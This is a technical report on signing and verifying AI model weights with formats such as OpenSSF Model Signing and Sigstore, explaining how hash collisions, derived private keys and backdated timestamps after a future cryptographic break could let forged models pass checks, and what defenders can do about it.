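# Securing model weight and update signing against future cryptographic breaks

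## How signatures vouch for models, updates and agents

A digital signature is a short value that a signer computes from a file and a secret number, the private key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching number, the public key. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed the idea in 1976, and signatures are now the usual way for one computer to decide whether to trust a file from another. A phone, for example, checks a signature before it installs an update. AI developers also sign model weights (the large files of numbers that make up a trained model) and the software around them. Some processors sign reports on what they are running, and AI agents, programs that act for a person or a company, present signed credentials to show whom they act for.

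Anyone who could produce such signatures without the private key could make untrustworthy files and programs pass all these checks. A large quantum computer would make this possible for the signature algorithms in common use today, and a mathematical advance might do so sooner.

A hospital that downloads the weights of a medical model has probably never dealt with the laboratory that published them. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) notes that the team that trains a model is generally not the team that uses it. Between them stands a model hub, a public site for sharing models. Hugging Face alone holds more than two million, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026). Without signatures, the hospital has to trust the hub, its staff, and the laboratory's care with its own passwords. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*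 (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) cites researchers who found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens. Such a leak could let a stranger upload a model under somebody else's name. With a signature, the hospital can check the file itself, regardless of how it arrived.

### From a file to a signature

The largest open model that Meiklejohn and colleagues tested, Llama-3.1-405B, takes up about 2,276 gigabytes with all its files. Because weights can be this large, the laboratory starts by hashing them. A hash function turns a file of any length into a fingerprint of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for the common function SHA-256. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US government's specification for signatures, requires a hash function to be one-way, so that nobody can work out an input that produces a given hash, and collision-resistant, so that nobody can find two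 inputs with the same hash. Collisions exist, since there are more possible files than 32-byte values, but finding one must be infeasible.

Three procedures do the rest. Write *M* for the weights, *H(M)* for their hash, *sk* for the private key and *pk* for the public key:

- KeyGen produces a matching pair (*sk*, *pk*).
- Sign(*sk*, *H(M)*) produces the signature *σ*.
- Verify(*pk*, *H(M)*, *σ*) returns "accept" or "reject".

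The laboratory runs KeyGen once, keeps *sk* secret and distributes *pk*. For each release, it hashes the weights, signs the hash and uploads the signature *σ* with the weights. The hospital downloads both, hashes the file it received and runs Verify. If even one byte changed on the way, the hash differs and the check fails. According to NIST, the hospital may not infer from a failure that the weights are bad, only that it cannot verify this signature on them with this key.

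Hashing takes nearly all the time. On a server with 128 virtual processors, Meiklejohn and colleagues needed about 32 minutes to hash Llama-3.1-405B, while checking a signature added around six milliseconds.

### Certificates and trust anchors

The example so far has assumed that the hospital already had the laboratory's public key. If the hospital got the key from the same web page as the weights, an impostor could have put both there. NIST points out that anyone can generate a key pair, sign a message and claim that the signer was the President of the United States. The signature would verify, but nothing would show that the key belonged to the President.

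A certificate makes that connection. It is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular name for a limited time, and the signer is a certificate authority, an organisation that checks such claims. Checking the authority's signature requires another public key, and so on, until the hospital's software reaches a key that it accepts without further proof, called a trust anchor. *Trust Anchor Format* (Housley, Ashmore and Wallace, 2010) defines a trust anchor as a public key that stands for an authoritative entity, plus data that limit what the entity may vouch for. Operating systems and browsers come with a list of such keys already installed.

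In the example, the anchor's key might sign a certificate for an intermediate authority, whose key signs a certificate for the laboratory, whose key signs the weights. The hospital's verifier, which may be a program or a device, checks all three signatures. It also applies the internet's standard conditions for a chain, which *Certificate Chain and Certification Path Validation* restates. The trust anchor must have issued the first certificate, the party named in each certificate must have issued the next one, and every certificate must have been valid at the time in question.

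In this arrangement, the anchor's key carries the greatest risk. Breaking the laboratory's key lets an attacker sign false weights in the laboratory's name, but breaking the anchor's key lets them certify a new key in the name of the laboratory or any other developer, without breaking the real ones. Housley and colleagues note that restrictions attached to an anchor, such as limits on the names it may certify, also bind an intruder who holds its private key, provided that verifiers enforce them. NIST advises authorities to use RSA keys at least as long as those of their customers.

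### What a valid signature shows

If every check passes, the hospital knows that someone used the private key matching the laboratory's public key to sign exactly these bytes. Meiklejohn and colleagues stress that a signature alone gives the user no information about what a model does or how its makers produced it. A model with a valid signature could still perform poorly or recommend lethal doses. To vouch for the training data or code, the laboratory would have to sign a separate statement about them, called a provenance attestation, and the hospital would still have to trust that the statement was true.

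The hospital also can't tell from a valid signature whether the laboratory meant to sign. In key theft, an intruder copies the private key or gets into the signing machine, and can then make signatures that pass every test without breaking the cryptography.

The signature also covers only the bytes that went into the hash. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) considers releases with intact weights but altered accompanying code, which would pass a check on the weights alone. If the hospital compresses the weights to fit a smaller machine, the old signature won't match the new file. An old release with a known fault will still pass unless the verifier also checks dates or version numbers.

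### What counts as forgery

A forgery is a signature that passes verification even though the private key's holder never made it. Cryptographers needed a more precise definition because people kept calling schemes "secure" without saying which attacks they resisted. Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest gave one in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks* (1988).

They ranked the ways to break a signature scheme. In a total break, the attacker computes the private key. In a universal forgery, he finds another efficient way to sign any message. In a selective forgery, he forges a signature on one particular message he picked beforehand, and in an existential forgery, he forges one on some message, possibly gibberish. They also ranked what the attacker has to work with, from the public key alone up to an adaptive chosen-message attack, in which the real signer signs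 whatever the attacker submits and the attacker picks each message after seeing the earlier signatures.

The standard security goal combines the most modest kind of success with the most generous kind of attack:

1. The attacker receives the public key *pk*.
2. He obtains signatures on messages *m₁*, …, *m_q* of his choice, picking each in the light of the earlier signatures.
3. He outputs a message *m\** and a signature *σ\**. He wins if Verify accepts them and *m\** is not one of the messages from step 2.

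A scheme meets the goal if no attacker using a feasible amount of computing has more than a negligible probability of winning. Formally, "feasible" means that the running time grows at most polynomially with a security parameter *k*, which governs things like key length. "Negligible" means that the probability falls below one over every polynomial in *k* as *k* grows.

Step 2 is realistic, though it may look too generous. Goldwasser and colleagues had in mind a notary, who must sign more or less whatever clients bring in. A laboratory's automated release system is similar because it signs what the developers submit, and the public can see the results.

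Under the condition in step 3, passing around a genuine signature is not forgery, and neither is getting the real signer to sign something harmful. The intruder in the laboratory's signing machine therefore did not forge a signature, and a better signature algorithm would not have stopped him.

An existential forgery might not hurt the hospital, because random bytes with a valid signature are not a working model. An attacker needs at least a selective forgery to pass off doctored weights. But if a scheme prevents even existential forgeries, nobody has to guess in advance which messages could do damage.

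### Three assumptions

A signature depends on a sound hash function, a hard mathematical problem and a secret private key. If any one of them fails, the signature can no longer be trusted.

If an attacker could prepare two sets of weights with the same hash, one harmless and one harmful, and persuade the laboratory to sign the harmless set, the signature would also be valid for the harmful one. Under NIST's standard, an RSA signature is therefore at most as strong as the weaker of its key and its hash, so a longer key cannot make up for a weak hash. EdDSA, one of the algorithms below, takes the message itself as input instead of a hash, but this changes little for model weights if the message is itself a record of their hashes.

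The hard problem depends on the algorithm. RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring. Its public key contains a number *n* = *p* × *q*, and anyone who can recover the primes *p* and *q* can compute the private key. NIST requires *n* to have at least 2,048 bits, which is over 600 decimal digits. ECDSA relies on the discrete logarithm problem on elliptic curves. The private key is a number *d*, and the public key is the point *Q* found by adding a fixed point *G* on the curve to itself *d* times. Computing *Q* from *d* is quick, but recovering *d* from *Q* is supposed to be infeasible. IEEE's *Digital signatures* explains that EdDSA relies on the same kind of problem on a different family of curves, the twisted Edwards curves. NIST estimated in 2023 that a 256-bit curve, the size much model signing uses, has a strength of at least 128 bits, which means an attacker would need roughly 2¹²⁸ operations.

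Nobody has proved that these problems are hard. People believe they are because capable researchers have tried to solve them for decades and failed, but a new method could overturn that evidence. HashiCorp's *Harvest now, decrypt later* notes that Shor's algorithm, a procedure for quantum computers, solves both factoring and discrete logarithms. On a large enough machine, which does not yet exist, it would give the attacker the private key, a total break in the 1988 sense. NIST therefore does not expect RSA, ECDSA or EdDSA to withstand a large quantum computer, and it has since standardised post-quantum signatures to replace them.

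The assumption could also fail without a quantum computer. On 2 December 2026, three US government offices announced that American AI companies, which they did not name, had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, according to Robinson's *NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office say AI firms disclosed* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic then confirmed that they had found weaknesses, which do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026). The New York Times has since reported that the problem is a major vulnerability in elliptic-curve cryptography, according to Tangermann's *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (2026). If the vulnerability extends to signatures, it threatens ECDSA and EdDSA even without quantum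 hardware.

New mathematics can also break a signature scheme without revealing the private key. Goldwasser and colleagues recount how John Pollard defeated a scheme from the early 1980s by finding a way to sign any given message without the key.

The signer must also keep the private key secret, which takes more than storing it securely. ECDSA needs a fresh secret number for every signature, and the signer must protect that number too. NIST also warns that devices can leak key material through side channels, which are physical traces such as timing or power use, even when the algorithm itself is unbroken.

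### Secrecy and authenticity

Public discussion of quantum computers mostly concerns secrecy. An eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic now and read it once a quantum computer can break the encryption. Officials take this seriously because some data collected today could still do damage if decrypted a decade from now, as Martin writes in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). The sender can do nothing about it afterwards, because the eavesdropper already has the recording.

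Unlike broken encryption, a forged signature does harm only if some verifier still accepts the key. Suppose the hospital sends patient records over an encrypted link in 2026 and removes the laboratory's ECDSA key from its systems in 2031. An attacker who breaks both the link's encryption and the ECDSA key in 2035 can read the 2026 records, but he cannot use the old key to get the hospital to load false weights, because its systems no longer accept that key.

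If the hospital never removed the key, though, it is worse off than a victim of eavesdropping, because the attacker can now install his own model in its wards. *What Is Trust Now, Forge Later (TNFL)?* names this threat, in which someone breaks a key that people trust today and uses it to sign false artifacts. This report shortens the name to "forge later".

Waiting to replace signatures until a break is close works only if the defenders learn of the break in time and can reach every verifier that holds the old key, and neither is certain. An attacker has good reason to keep a break secret, and a signature made with a recovered private key looks exactly like a real one. A break also casts doubt on genuine old signatures, because the hospital can no longer tell from the signature alone whether the laboratory made it in 2026 or a forger made it in 2035.

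### What AI systems sign

The same check appears in four places around an AI system, with different signers and verifiers.

| What carries the signature | Who or what signs | Who checks, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The laboratory that publishes the model | The hospital's download or loading tool, before it runs the model |
| Software and firmware updates | The maker of the software or device | The installer or the device itself, before it installs the update |
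| Hardware reports (hardware attestation) | A key inside the chip, which the manufacturer certifies | A remote party, before it entrusts the machine with weights or patient data |
| Agent credentials | The organisation that issues the agent's identity | Any service the agent contacts, before it acts on a request |

The chip maker NVIDIA already signs every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, using a format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), according to a reference in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026).

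A broken key stays dangerous much longer in some of these cases than in others. The hospital's staff can delete a public key from a download tool in an afternoon. If a manufacturer has written the key into a chip's read-only memory, somebody may have to replace the chip.

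## How model files are signed and checked today

NVIDIA's signatures use the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer developed it with the OpenSSF. Version 1.0 of the signing library came out in April 2025, and the specification followed in June. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (2025) that the format works for any type of model file and for models of any size.

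A published model is usually a folder containing the weights, a configuration file that describes the model's structure, and a tokenizer that turns text into numbers the model can process. OMS signs a list of the files' hashes. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that if a laboratory signed each file separately, users could mix signed files that don't belong together, and every signature would still pass. If the laboratory packed the folder into one archive and signed that, anyone who needed a single file would have to download and hash the whole archive.

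### From a folder to one signature

Suppose the laboratory releases a small model with three files: `config.json`, `weights-1` and `weights-2`. The signing tool takes five steps.

1. It hashes each file, which gives three values of 32 bytes: *h₁*, *h₂* and *h₃*.
2. It lists each file's path next to its hash. This list is the manifest, and the tool writes it in a fixed form so that the same files always produce the same bytes.
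3. It puts the manifest into an in-toto statement, an existing format for claims about software. A label in the statement marks it as a model signature.
4. It signs the statement *S*, giving *σ* = Sign(*sk*, *H(S)*), and places *S* and *σ* together in a wrapper called a Dead Simple Signing Envelope.
5. It adds whatever a verifier will need to check the signature, such as a public key or a certificate, and saves everything as one text file, `model.sig`. This outermost layer is called a Sigstore bundle, after the open-source signing project that designed it.

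The model files themselves stay as they were, so the laboratory can add a signature to an existing release without repackaging it.

The hospital's verifier works backwards. It checks *σ* on the statement, reads the three hashes from it, hashes the three files on its own disk, and compares. Now suppose an attacker changes one byte of `weights-2` on the way:

| File | Hash in the signed statement | Hash of the hospital's copy | Match |
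|---|---|---|---|
| `config.json` | *h₁* | *h₁* | yes |
| `weights-1` | *h₂* | *h₂* | yes |
| `weights-2` | *h₃* | *h₃′* | no |

The signature still verifies because the attacker hasn't changed the statement, but the third hash comparison fails, so the verifier rejects the model. If he also writes *h₃′* into the statement, all three hashes match but the signature fails. He could sign the altered statement with his own key, but the hospital expects the laboratory's key. To get the altered model accepted, he must forge the laboratory's signature on the altered statement, sign the statement with the laboratory's stolen key, or make an altered file that has the same hash as the original.

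Verification also fails if a file is missing. When Red Hat signed a copy of IBM's Granite 3.2 2B model, deleted its configuration file and ran the check again, the tool reported "Signature mismatch".

According to its documentation, Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* skips Git version-control files, and the signer can exclude others, such as a readme. By default, the manifest lists every other file in the folder, including code. It therefore covers most of what a check on the weights alone would miss, but not code that the model loads from elsewhere.

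For large files, the signer can have the tool hash one-gigabyte pieces in parallel, which makes the manifest longer. Llama-3.1-405B would need about 2,300 hashes, which total only about 73 kilobytes.

The statement can also hold claims beyond the hashes, such as a model card (a structured description of a model and its test results). Sigstore's library release *model-signing 1.1.1* (October 2025) leaves such claims for future work. It is still labeled "Alpha", although four months earlier Maruseac and colleagues had described the format as ready for adoption.

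### Keys, certificates and tokens

The library offers four ways to sign, and all of them produce the same kind of file.

With a bare key pair, the laboratory generates the keys itself, keeps the private key in a file and gives the public key to its users. This needs no outside service, but if the private key leaks, the laboratory has to tell every user to stop accepting the matching public key.

When a model is signed with a certificate, the bundle includes the whole certificate chain, so the hospital needs only the trust anchor. Companies that already run a certificate authority for their own software can use it for models too.

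A hardware token stores the private key and does the signing itself. The library communicates with the token through a standard interface, PKCS #11. An intruder on the signing machine can't simply copy the key out of a well-designed token, but may still be able to use the token to sign things while they have access.

The fourth option, Sigstore, is the default, and it does away with the long-lived key. Google (2025) recommended it for models on the grounds that the average developer would not want to manage keys and replace them after a compromise. Putting together the accounts in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* and Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026), a signature comes about like this:

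1. The signing tool creates a key pair for this one signature.
2. The signer logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft, which issues a token, a short-lived statement of who logged in.
3. The tool sends the token and the new public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio issues a certificate that binds the key to the login identity and lasts just long enough to sign one model.
4. The tool signs the statement with the new private key.
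5. The tool submits the signature and the certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, which is a public record that only ever grows. Rekor returns a timestamp and a proof that the entry is in the log.
6. The tool saves the certificate and the log's proof in the bundle. Nobody needs the private key again.

An automated release system can do the same. On GitHub Actions, for instance, the certificate identifies the workflow that built the model.

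This leaves no stored key to steal, but an attacker who takes over the laboratory's account can obtain a valid certificate in its name.

### What the log adds

The log exists to expose such misuse. If the laboratory watches the log for its own name, it will see a signature it didn't make. A rogue insider could still release models in the company's name, because the signature would verify like any other until somebody noticed the entry and acted on it. *Taming the Wild West of ML* overstates the protection when it suggests that the log stops such releases. Sigstore tells signers to monitor the log, and in October 2025 it was still developing a tool to do this for them.

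Somebody with the laboratory's login could log two different models, and each would pass the check for the user who received it. The log lets people discover that there were two, but it doesn't guarantee every user the same model, so Google's argument that it does is also too strong.

Rekor organizes its log as a Merkle tree. It hashes every entry, hashes the results together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. If anyone alters an old entry, the root changes, and people who kept an earlier root can tell. To confirm that an entry is in the log, a verifier needs one other hash for each level of the tree, or about log₂ *n* hashes for *n* entries. A log of eight entries requires three hashes, and a log of a billion requires about thirty. The verifier combines these hashes with the entry and checks that the result equals a root that the log's operator has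 signed.

The hospital can also accept the signature years after the certificate expired, because the log entry's timestamp shows that the signature was made while the certificate was valid.

### Which algorithms the tools use

SHA-256 is the default hash for model files under all four signing options. The signer can choose BLAKE2 or BLAKE3, two faster hash functions, instead. The signature algorithms vary a little more:

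| Signing option | Signature algorithm | What the verifier has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Sigstore (default) | ECDSA on the curve P-256, with SHA-256 | The expected login identity and the login provider |
| Bare key pair | An elliptic-curve key of the signer's own; the documented example uses P-256 | The public key |
| Certificate | Depends on the signer's key; the documentation names no default | The trust anchor's certificate |
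| Hardware token | An elliptic-curve key on P-256, P-384 or P-521 | The public key from the token, or the trust anchor's certificate |

NIST has standardised the elliptic curves P-256, P-384 and P-521, whose numbers give their sizes in bits. The larger curves would resist a brute-force attack for longer, but all three rely on the same discrete logarithm problem. Moving a signing key from a file into a hardware token makes the key harder to steal but does not protect it against a break of elliptic curves.

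Trail of Bits, a security company that has worked on Sigstore for two years, writes that most steps in Sigstore default to ECDSA on the P-256 curve, from issuing certificates to running the log. A default Sigstore signature thus relies on ECDSA when Fulcio certifies the key, when the signer uses it, and when the log confirms the entry. Since all three steps use the same curve, an attack that broke P-256 would compromise all of them.

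The developers chose this uniformity because systems that let users combine algorithms freely have a history of security holes. Sigstore now keeps a registry of approved combinations, which adds larger curves, Ed25519 (a form of EdDSA) and RSA. Trail of Bits has also written trial versions of two post-quantum algorithms, LMS and ML-DSA. The new choices are available in Cosign, Sigstore's general signing tool, but the model-signing library's Sigstore option, documented in Sigstore's *model_signing.signing*, has no setting for the algorithm.

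Other software may accept even fewer key types. For example, a third-party toolkit that writes the same kind of bundle allows only P-256 keys, according to its documentation, EQTY Lab's *Model Signing*.

### When to sign and when to check

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group whose contributors include staff of Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and IBM, approved its guidance on model signing, *Signing ML Artifacts*, in September 2025. CoSAI recommends the OMS format and advises laboratories to sign models as early as they can. If a laboratory signs only at publication, an insider can alter the weights between the end of training and the release, and the signature will cover the altered version. CoSAI suggests adding a second signature at publication so that users can also tell that the release went through the proper process.

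It recommends that users check a model right after downloading it and again just before loading it from disk into memory. The verifier should first decide whether to trust the signer, then check the signature and the hashes. OpenSSF adds that developers should check a model before building another model from it.

The coalition distinguishes three levels of maturity. At the first, a signature ties the model's bytes to a signer. At the second, developers who adapt a model sign their version and link it to the original's signature, so users can trace its lineage. At the third, signed statements also describe the training process and the model's properties, and software automatically controls which models may run. The OMS library currently provides the first level.

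Signing protects against a dishonest model hub altering a model only if the user requires a signature, though the guidance claims that it "completely eliminates" this risk. A hospital that also wants models from publishers who don't sign has to accept unsigned files. A dishonest hub could then alter a signed model's weights and delete its `model.sig`, and the hospital would notice only if it knew that the model's publisher always signs.

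The hospital also has to know whose signature to expect. Sigstore lets the verifying software work out the hashing settings from the signature file, but the user must name the key or identity. OMS has no directory that maps publishers to their signing identities, so users depend on each publisher to announce its identity through a channel they already trust.

### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA is the best-documented adopter. According to guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI, all of NVIDIA's own models in the NGC catalogue have carried an OMS signature since March 2025, and NGC was the first major hub to do this at scale. An NVIDIA employee co-edited the guidance, which includes no figures for how many models are signed or how many customers check the signatures.

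Google has promoted model signing and supplied some of its main developers. After the specification came out, HiddenLayer said Google's own use was at the prototype stage. Google owns Kaggle, a hub for models and datasets. *Taming the Wild West of ML* suggests that Kaggle and Hugging Face could use the library to check signatures on upload and show users the result. Red Hat also described integration with Hugging Face as a future possibility. No public announcement shows that either hub now checks OMS signatures on upload, and nobody has published a count of how many of their models have one.

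Even less is public about the leading AI laboratories. Someone from Anthropic co-chairs the coalition's technical steering committee, and Maruseac and colleagues thank contributors from Meta and Microsoft, but helping to write a standard doesn't show that a company uses it. No public record shows whether OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta routinely sign the weights they release. The laboratories that keep their best models on their own servers also haven't said whether they sign and check weights internally, where a swapped file could reach millions of users at once.

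### Files the signature does not cover

Even when a laboratory signs its weights, many people run a file that the signature doesn't cover. Full weights often need more memory than an ordinary computer has, so users download a quantised version, which stores each weight in fewer bits (for example, 4 instead of 16). A third party usually makes and uploads this version.

CoSAI's guidance tells anyone who quantises a model to sign the result. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* explains why that doesn't settle the matter. The new signature shows who made the file, but a dishonest quantiser could tamper with the weights and sign them just as validly. To find out whether the file really comes from the laboratory's model, somebody has to repeat the quantisation and compare the bytes. The study writes the process as

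*Q* = *T*(*W*, *θ*, *C*, *M*; *E*),

where *W* is the original weights, *θ* the recipe (how many bits each part of the model gets), *C* the calibration data that show which weights matter most, *M* the tokenizer and other extras, and *E* the computing environment, including the software version and compiler settings. If any of these is unknown, an honest repetition can produce different bytes, and a mismatch no longer proves tampering.

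The researchers took the 200 GGUF repositories with the most downloads on Hugging Face in August 2026. GGUF is a popular format for quantised models. Two repositories contained no model weights, which left 198 from 61 publishers. The researchers examined one file from each repository and found that no publisher had recorded everything an outsider would need to reproduce the file bit for bit.

That number may mislead, because GGUF has no field for the computing environment, so no file could have passed that part of the test. Descriptions on the repositories' web pages could have supplied this information, but only 19 named the version of the quantising software, and none gave the full environment. The source weights and any calibration data were easier to find. Both were available for 148 of the 198, although this is an upper estimate because it sometimes counts the weights of a parent model.

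A smaller trial shows that some publishers are close to making their files reproducible. The researchers tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories by one publisher, who discloses an unusual amount of detail. They reproduced only one file using the information on the web pages. After adding the exact recipe and a compiler setting that controls how the processor rounds when it multiplies and adds, they reproduced seven on ordinary x86 processors and five on the ARM processor they tested. The file that failed on both came from an older version of the software, which tailored its calculations to the machine it ran on.

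Calibration data were harder to reproduce. When the researchers recomputed them for one model from the same text, none of the 186 entries exactly matched the published values, and using the recomputed data changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights. Publishers therefore need to release the calibration file itself, with its hash.

The trial covered only a few models, mostly from the Qwen family and none larger than 7 billion parameters, and used one program, llama.cpp, running on CPUs. Methods that quantise on GPUs may behave differently. The study also gives no figures for how many of the 198 repositories had a signature or how many people run quantised files instead of the originals. If the original weights are malicious, a faithful quantised copy will be too.

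Under the proposed remedy, the quantiser would sign a statement listing everything used to produce the file, so that independent parties could repeat the work and publish their results in a transparency log. One compiler setting made results from the two tested types of processor match in nearly every case, with no measurable loss of quality in the one model the researchers checked. As of September 2026, llama.cpp had not made this setting the default.

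An individual draft on AI model lifecycle attestation, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), covers part of this. It records hashes of the source weights, the quantised file and the quantising tool, along with the error allowed in each layer. According to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, it does not require the calibration data, and the tool's hash identifies the program but does not provide a way to rebuild it. The draft is at an early stage, and the IETF, which sets internet standards, has not endorsed it.

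As long as popular quantised files lack such a link to the original, an attacker can reach their users by uploading a doctored version under a plausible name, without breaking a signature algorithm.

### The time it takes to check

Another reason to skip a check is that it takes time. Meiklejohn and colleagues took 32 minutes to hash Llama-3.1-405B, a rate of about 1.2 gigabytes per second. That may be acceptable once, after a download, but it is a long delay to add each time a server loads the model, which is when the coalition would most like the check to happen.

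Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, propose moving the hashing from the main processor to the graphics processor (GPU), which already runs the model. They estimate that hashing a 100-gigabyte model takes several minutes on a main processor and would take seconds on a GPU. They also estimate that a company with 10,000 model variants of 50 gigabytes each would need 50 to 100 hours to check them all on main processors. They argue that the change would improve security too, because an attacker with access to the machine could otherwise alter the weights after the main processor checks them and before they reach the GPU.

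These estimates are slightly inconsistent. At the speed implied by the 50 to 100 hours, 100 gigabytes would take about a minute, not several. The described connection to the GPU carries 32 gigabytes per second, so transferring a 100-gigabyte model takes at least three seconds. Cutting the time from a minute to seconds would still be useful.

In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) describe a system that splits a model's weights into small blocks, hashes thousands of them at once on the GPU and combines the results in a Merkle tree. The largest model they tested, GPT2-XL, has 1.6 billion parameters and took up to 26 seconds to hash on the CPU, depending on the hash function. Their fastest design was 11 to 269 times as fast as the CPU.

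The factor of 269 applies to SHA3, a newer hash function that the main processor computes slowly. The gain was smaller for SHA-256, the default in OMS, because modern processors have special instructions for it. Across the designs and models tested, the GPU was between 1.1 and 30 times as fast on the main test machine, and up to about 52 times as fast on a data-centre chip. A Merkle tree also produces a different hash from ordinary SHA-256 for the same file, so a verifier could not compare Sentry's output with the hashes in a standard OMS manifest. Publishers would have to sign the new kind of hash as well.

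Sentry runs only on NVIDIA chips, and Gan and Ghodsi did not test it on anything near the size of today's largest models. GPT2-XL takes up less than 9 gigabytes and fits on one GPU. Llama-3.1-405B's files are over 250 times as large, so a system like Sentry would have to hash them in pieces or spread the work over many chips.

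## What an attacker could forge after a break

Every check described so far relies on a hash function and a signature algorithm, and the damage from a break depends on which of them fails and how. Below, "old" signatures are those made before an attack became feasible, and "new" signatures are those made after.

### Collisions, second preimages and derived keys

In a collision attack, the attacker makes two files with the same hash, gets the laboratory to sign one, and attaches the signature to the other. *Attacks on Cryptographic Hashes in Internet Protocols* (Hoffman and Schneier, 2005) gives the example of a contractor who prepares two agreements with the same hash, one for $10 and one for $10,000. The client signs the $10 agreement, and his signature is also valid for the $10,000 one. In court, the client can produce the agreement he signed, and the matching hashes will be evidence of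 fraud, since two documents practically never share a hash by accident. When a program loads a model automatically, nobody is there to raise that objection.

The attacker needs some control over what the laboratory signs, perhaps by contributing one file to a release. Old signatures are safe because the laboratory settled the contents of the signed files before anyone could have prepared two files with the same hash, but new signatures are at risk until the laboratory changes its hash function.

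In 2005 Schneier wanted everyone to start moving to SHA-256 at once, while Hoffman preferred to wait, partly because nobody had shown that hash collisions did any real-world harm. The Flame malware, discovered in 2012, later used a collision to pass as Microsoft software.

In a second-preimage attack, the attacker takes the laboratory's genuine weights and finds a different file with the same hash, without any help from the signer. The laboratory's signature on the genuine weights, whether old or new, is then valid for the false file too. The false file also matches any copy of that hash the hospital has recorded for itself.

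Finding a second preimage is much harder than finding a collision. For an ideal hash function with an *L*-bit output, a collision takes about 2^(*L*/2) attempts and a second preimage about 2^*L*. For SHA-256, those figures are 2¹²⁸ and 2²⁵⁶, so finding a second preimage takes 2¹²⁸ times as much work. In practice, collision attacks have also come first. When Hoffman and Schneier wrote, a researcher could find collisions in the older function MD5 within eight hours on a 1.6 GHz computer, but nobody had a practical second-preimage attack on it.

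Quantum computers change little for hash functions. In the NIST draft *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2024) do not expect to have to replace today's hash standards. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) puts the strength of SHA-256 at 128 bits even against Grover's algorithm, a quantum search procedure.

The more pressing danger is that an attacker could derive the private key from the public key. The attacker could then sign any file in the laboratory's name, so a new signature would no longer be evidence that a file came from the laboratory. A method of signing arbitrary files without recovering the key would have the same effect.

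After a break, the attacker still can't make a genuine signature from 2026 match another file, as long as the hash function remains secure. But he can create a new signature and claim it dates from 2026, and the hospital can't tell the two apart by verifying them. If the hospital verified its weights before the break and nobody has changed them since, that copy is as trustworthy as it was. Verifying it again after the break would add no assurance.

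| Break | What the attacker needs | Old signatures | New signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Influence over a file before the laboratory signs it | Safe | In danger |
| Second preimage | Any file that the laboratory has signed | In danger | In danger |
| Derived private key | The public key | Genuine ones still fit only their own files, but nobody can tell them from forgeries with a false date | In danger |

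### How far each key reaches

The harm from a derived key also depends on where the key sits in the chain of trust.

| Key the attacker derives | What he could do with it | What would still limit him |
|---|---|---|
| One publisher's model key | Sign any file as that publisher | Only verifiers that accept this key are at risk |
| An intermediate certificate's key | Certify new keys in the name of any publisher the intermediate may vouch for | Limits on names, if verifiers enforce them |
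| A trust anchor's key | Create new intermediates, and through them impersonate anyone under the anchor | Only verifiers that hold this anchor are at risk |
| A transparency log's key | Confirm entries that the public log doesn't contain, with dates of his choice | He still needs a signature that passes as the publisher's |
| A timestamping key | Give any file or signature a false date | He still needs a signature that passes as the publisher's |

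Sigstore's *Threat Model* describes what an attacker could do after taking over one of its services, and notes that someone with the service's signing key would not need to break in. An attacker with one user's account can sign whatever that user may sign. An attacker who controls the login provider can sign for every account there, and one who controls Fulcio, the certificate authority, can issue certificates for any identity at any provider. The administrators could recover from a Fulcio takeover by using Sigstore's root of trust to revoke Fulcio's key. If the attacker controls the root of trust, they can impersonate all the services, and the administrators can't recover without regaining control of it.

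Five people in different organisations and places keep Sigstore's root keys offline, and three of them must sign any change to the most important keys. This is a good defence against theft, because a thief would have to reach three people. It protects much less against a mathematical break. Verifiers need the five public keys, so an attacker can get them too and derive the private keys without access to the offline machines. If all the keys use the same algorithm, requiring three signatures only means the attacker must run the computation three times instead of once.

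An attacker who can derive private keys from public ones could also recover Sigstore's single-use keys. Each private key is discarded after one signature, but its public key remains in a certificate that anyone can look up. Because the certificate will have expired, the attacker would also need a forged log timestamp that dates the new signature to when the certificate was valid. By default, the signer's key and the log's key both use the P-256 curve, so breaking that curve would expose both.

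### Backdating

An attacker can also use a false date to get forged weights accepted by a hospital that has retired the broken algorithm. Suppose the hospital rejects ECDSA signatures made after 2030 but still accepts earlier ones, because some of its older models have no other signatures. In 2035 an attacker derives the laboratory's key. He alters a set of weights, dates the accompanying statement 12 March 2028, and signs it with that key.

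The hospital's verifier accepts the model because the signature matches the laboratory's key and the certificate was valid on 12 March 2028, which is before the cutoff. The cutoff fails to stop the forgery because the forger supplied the only evidence for the date.

Barker (2009) wrote in NIST's guidance on the timing of signatures that a stated signing time gives no assurance unless the verifier has grounds to trust it. NIST withdrew the guidance in July 2025 (NIST, 2025), but the warning still stands, because NIST proposed the withdrawal on the grounds that other standards bodies now covered timestamps more fully.

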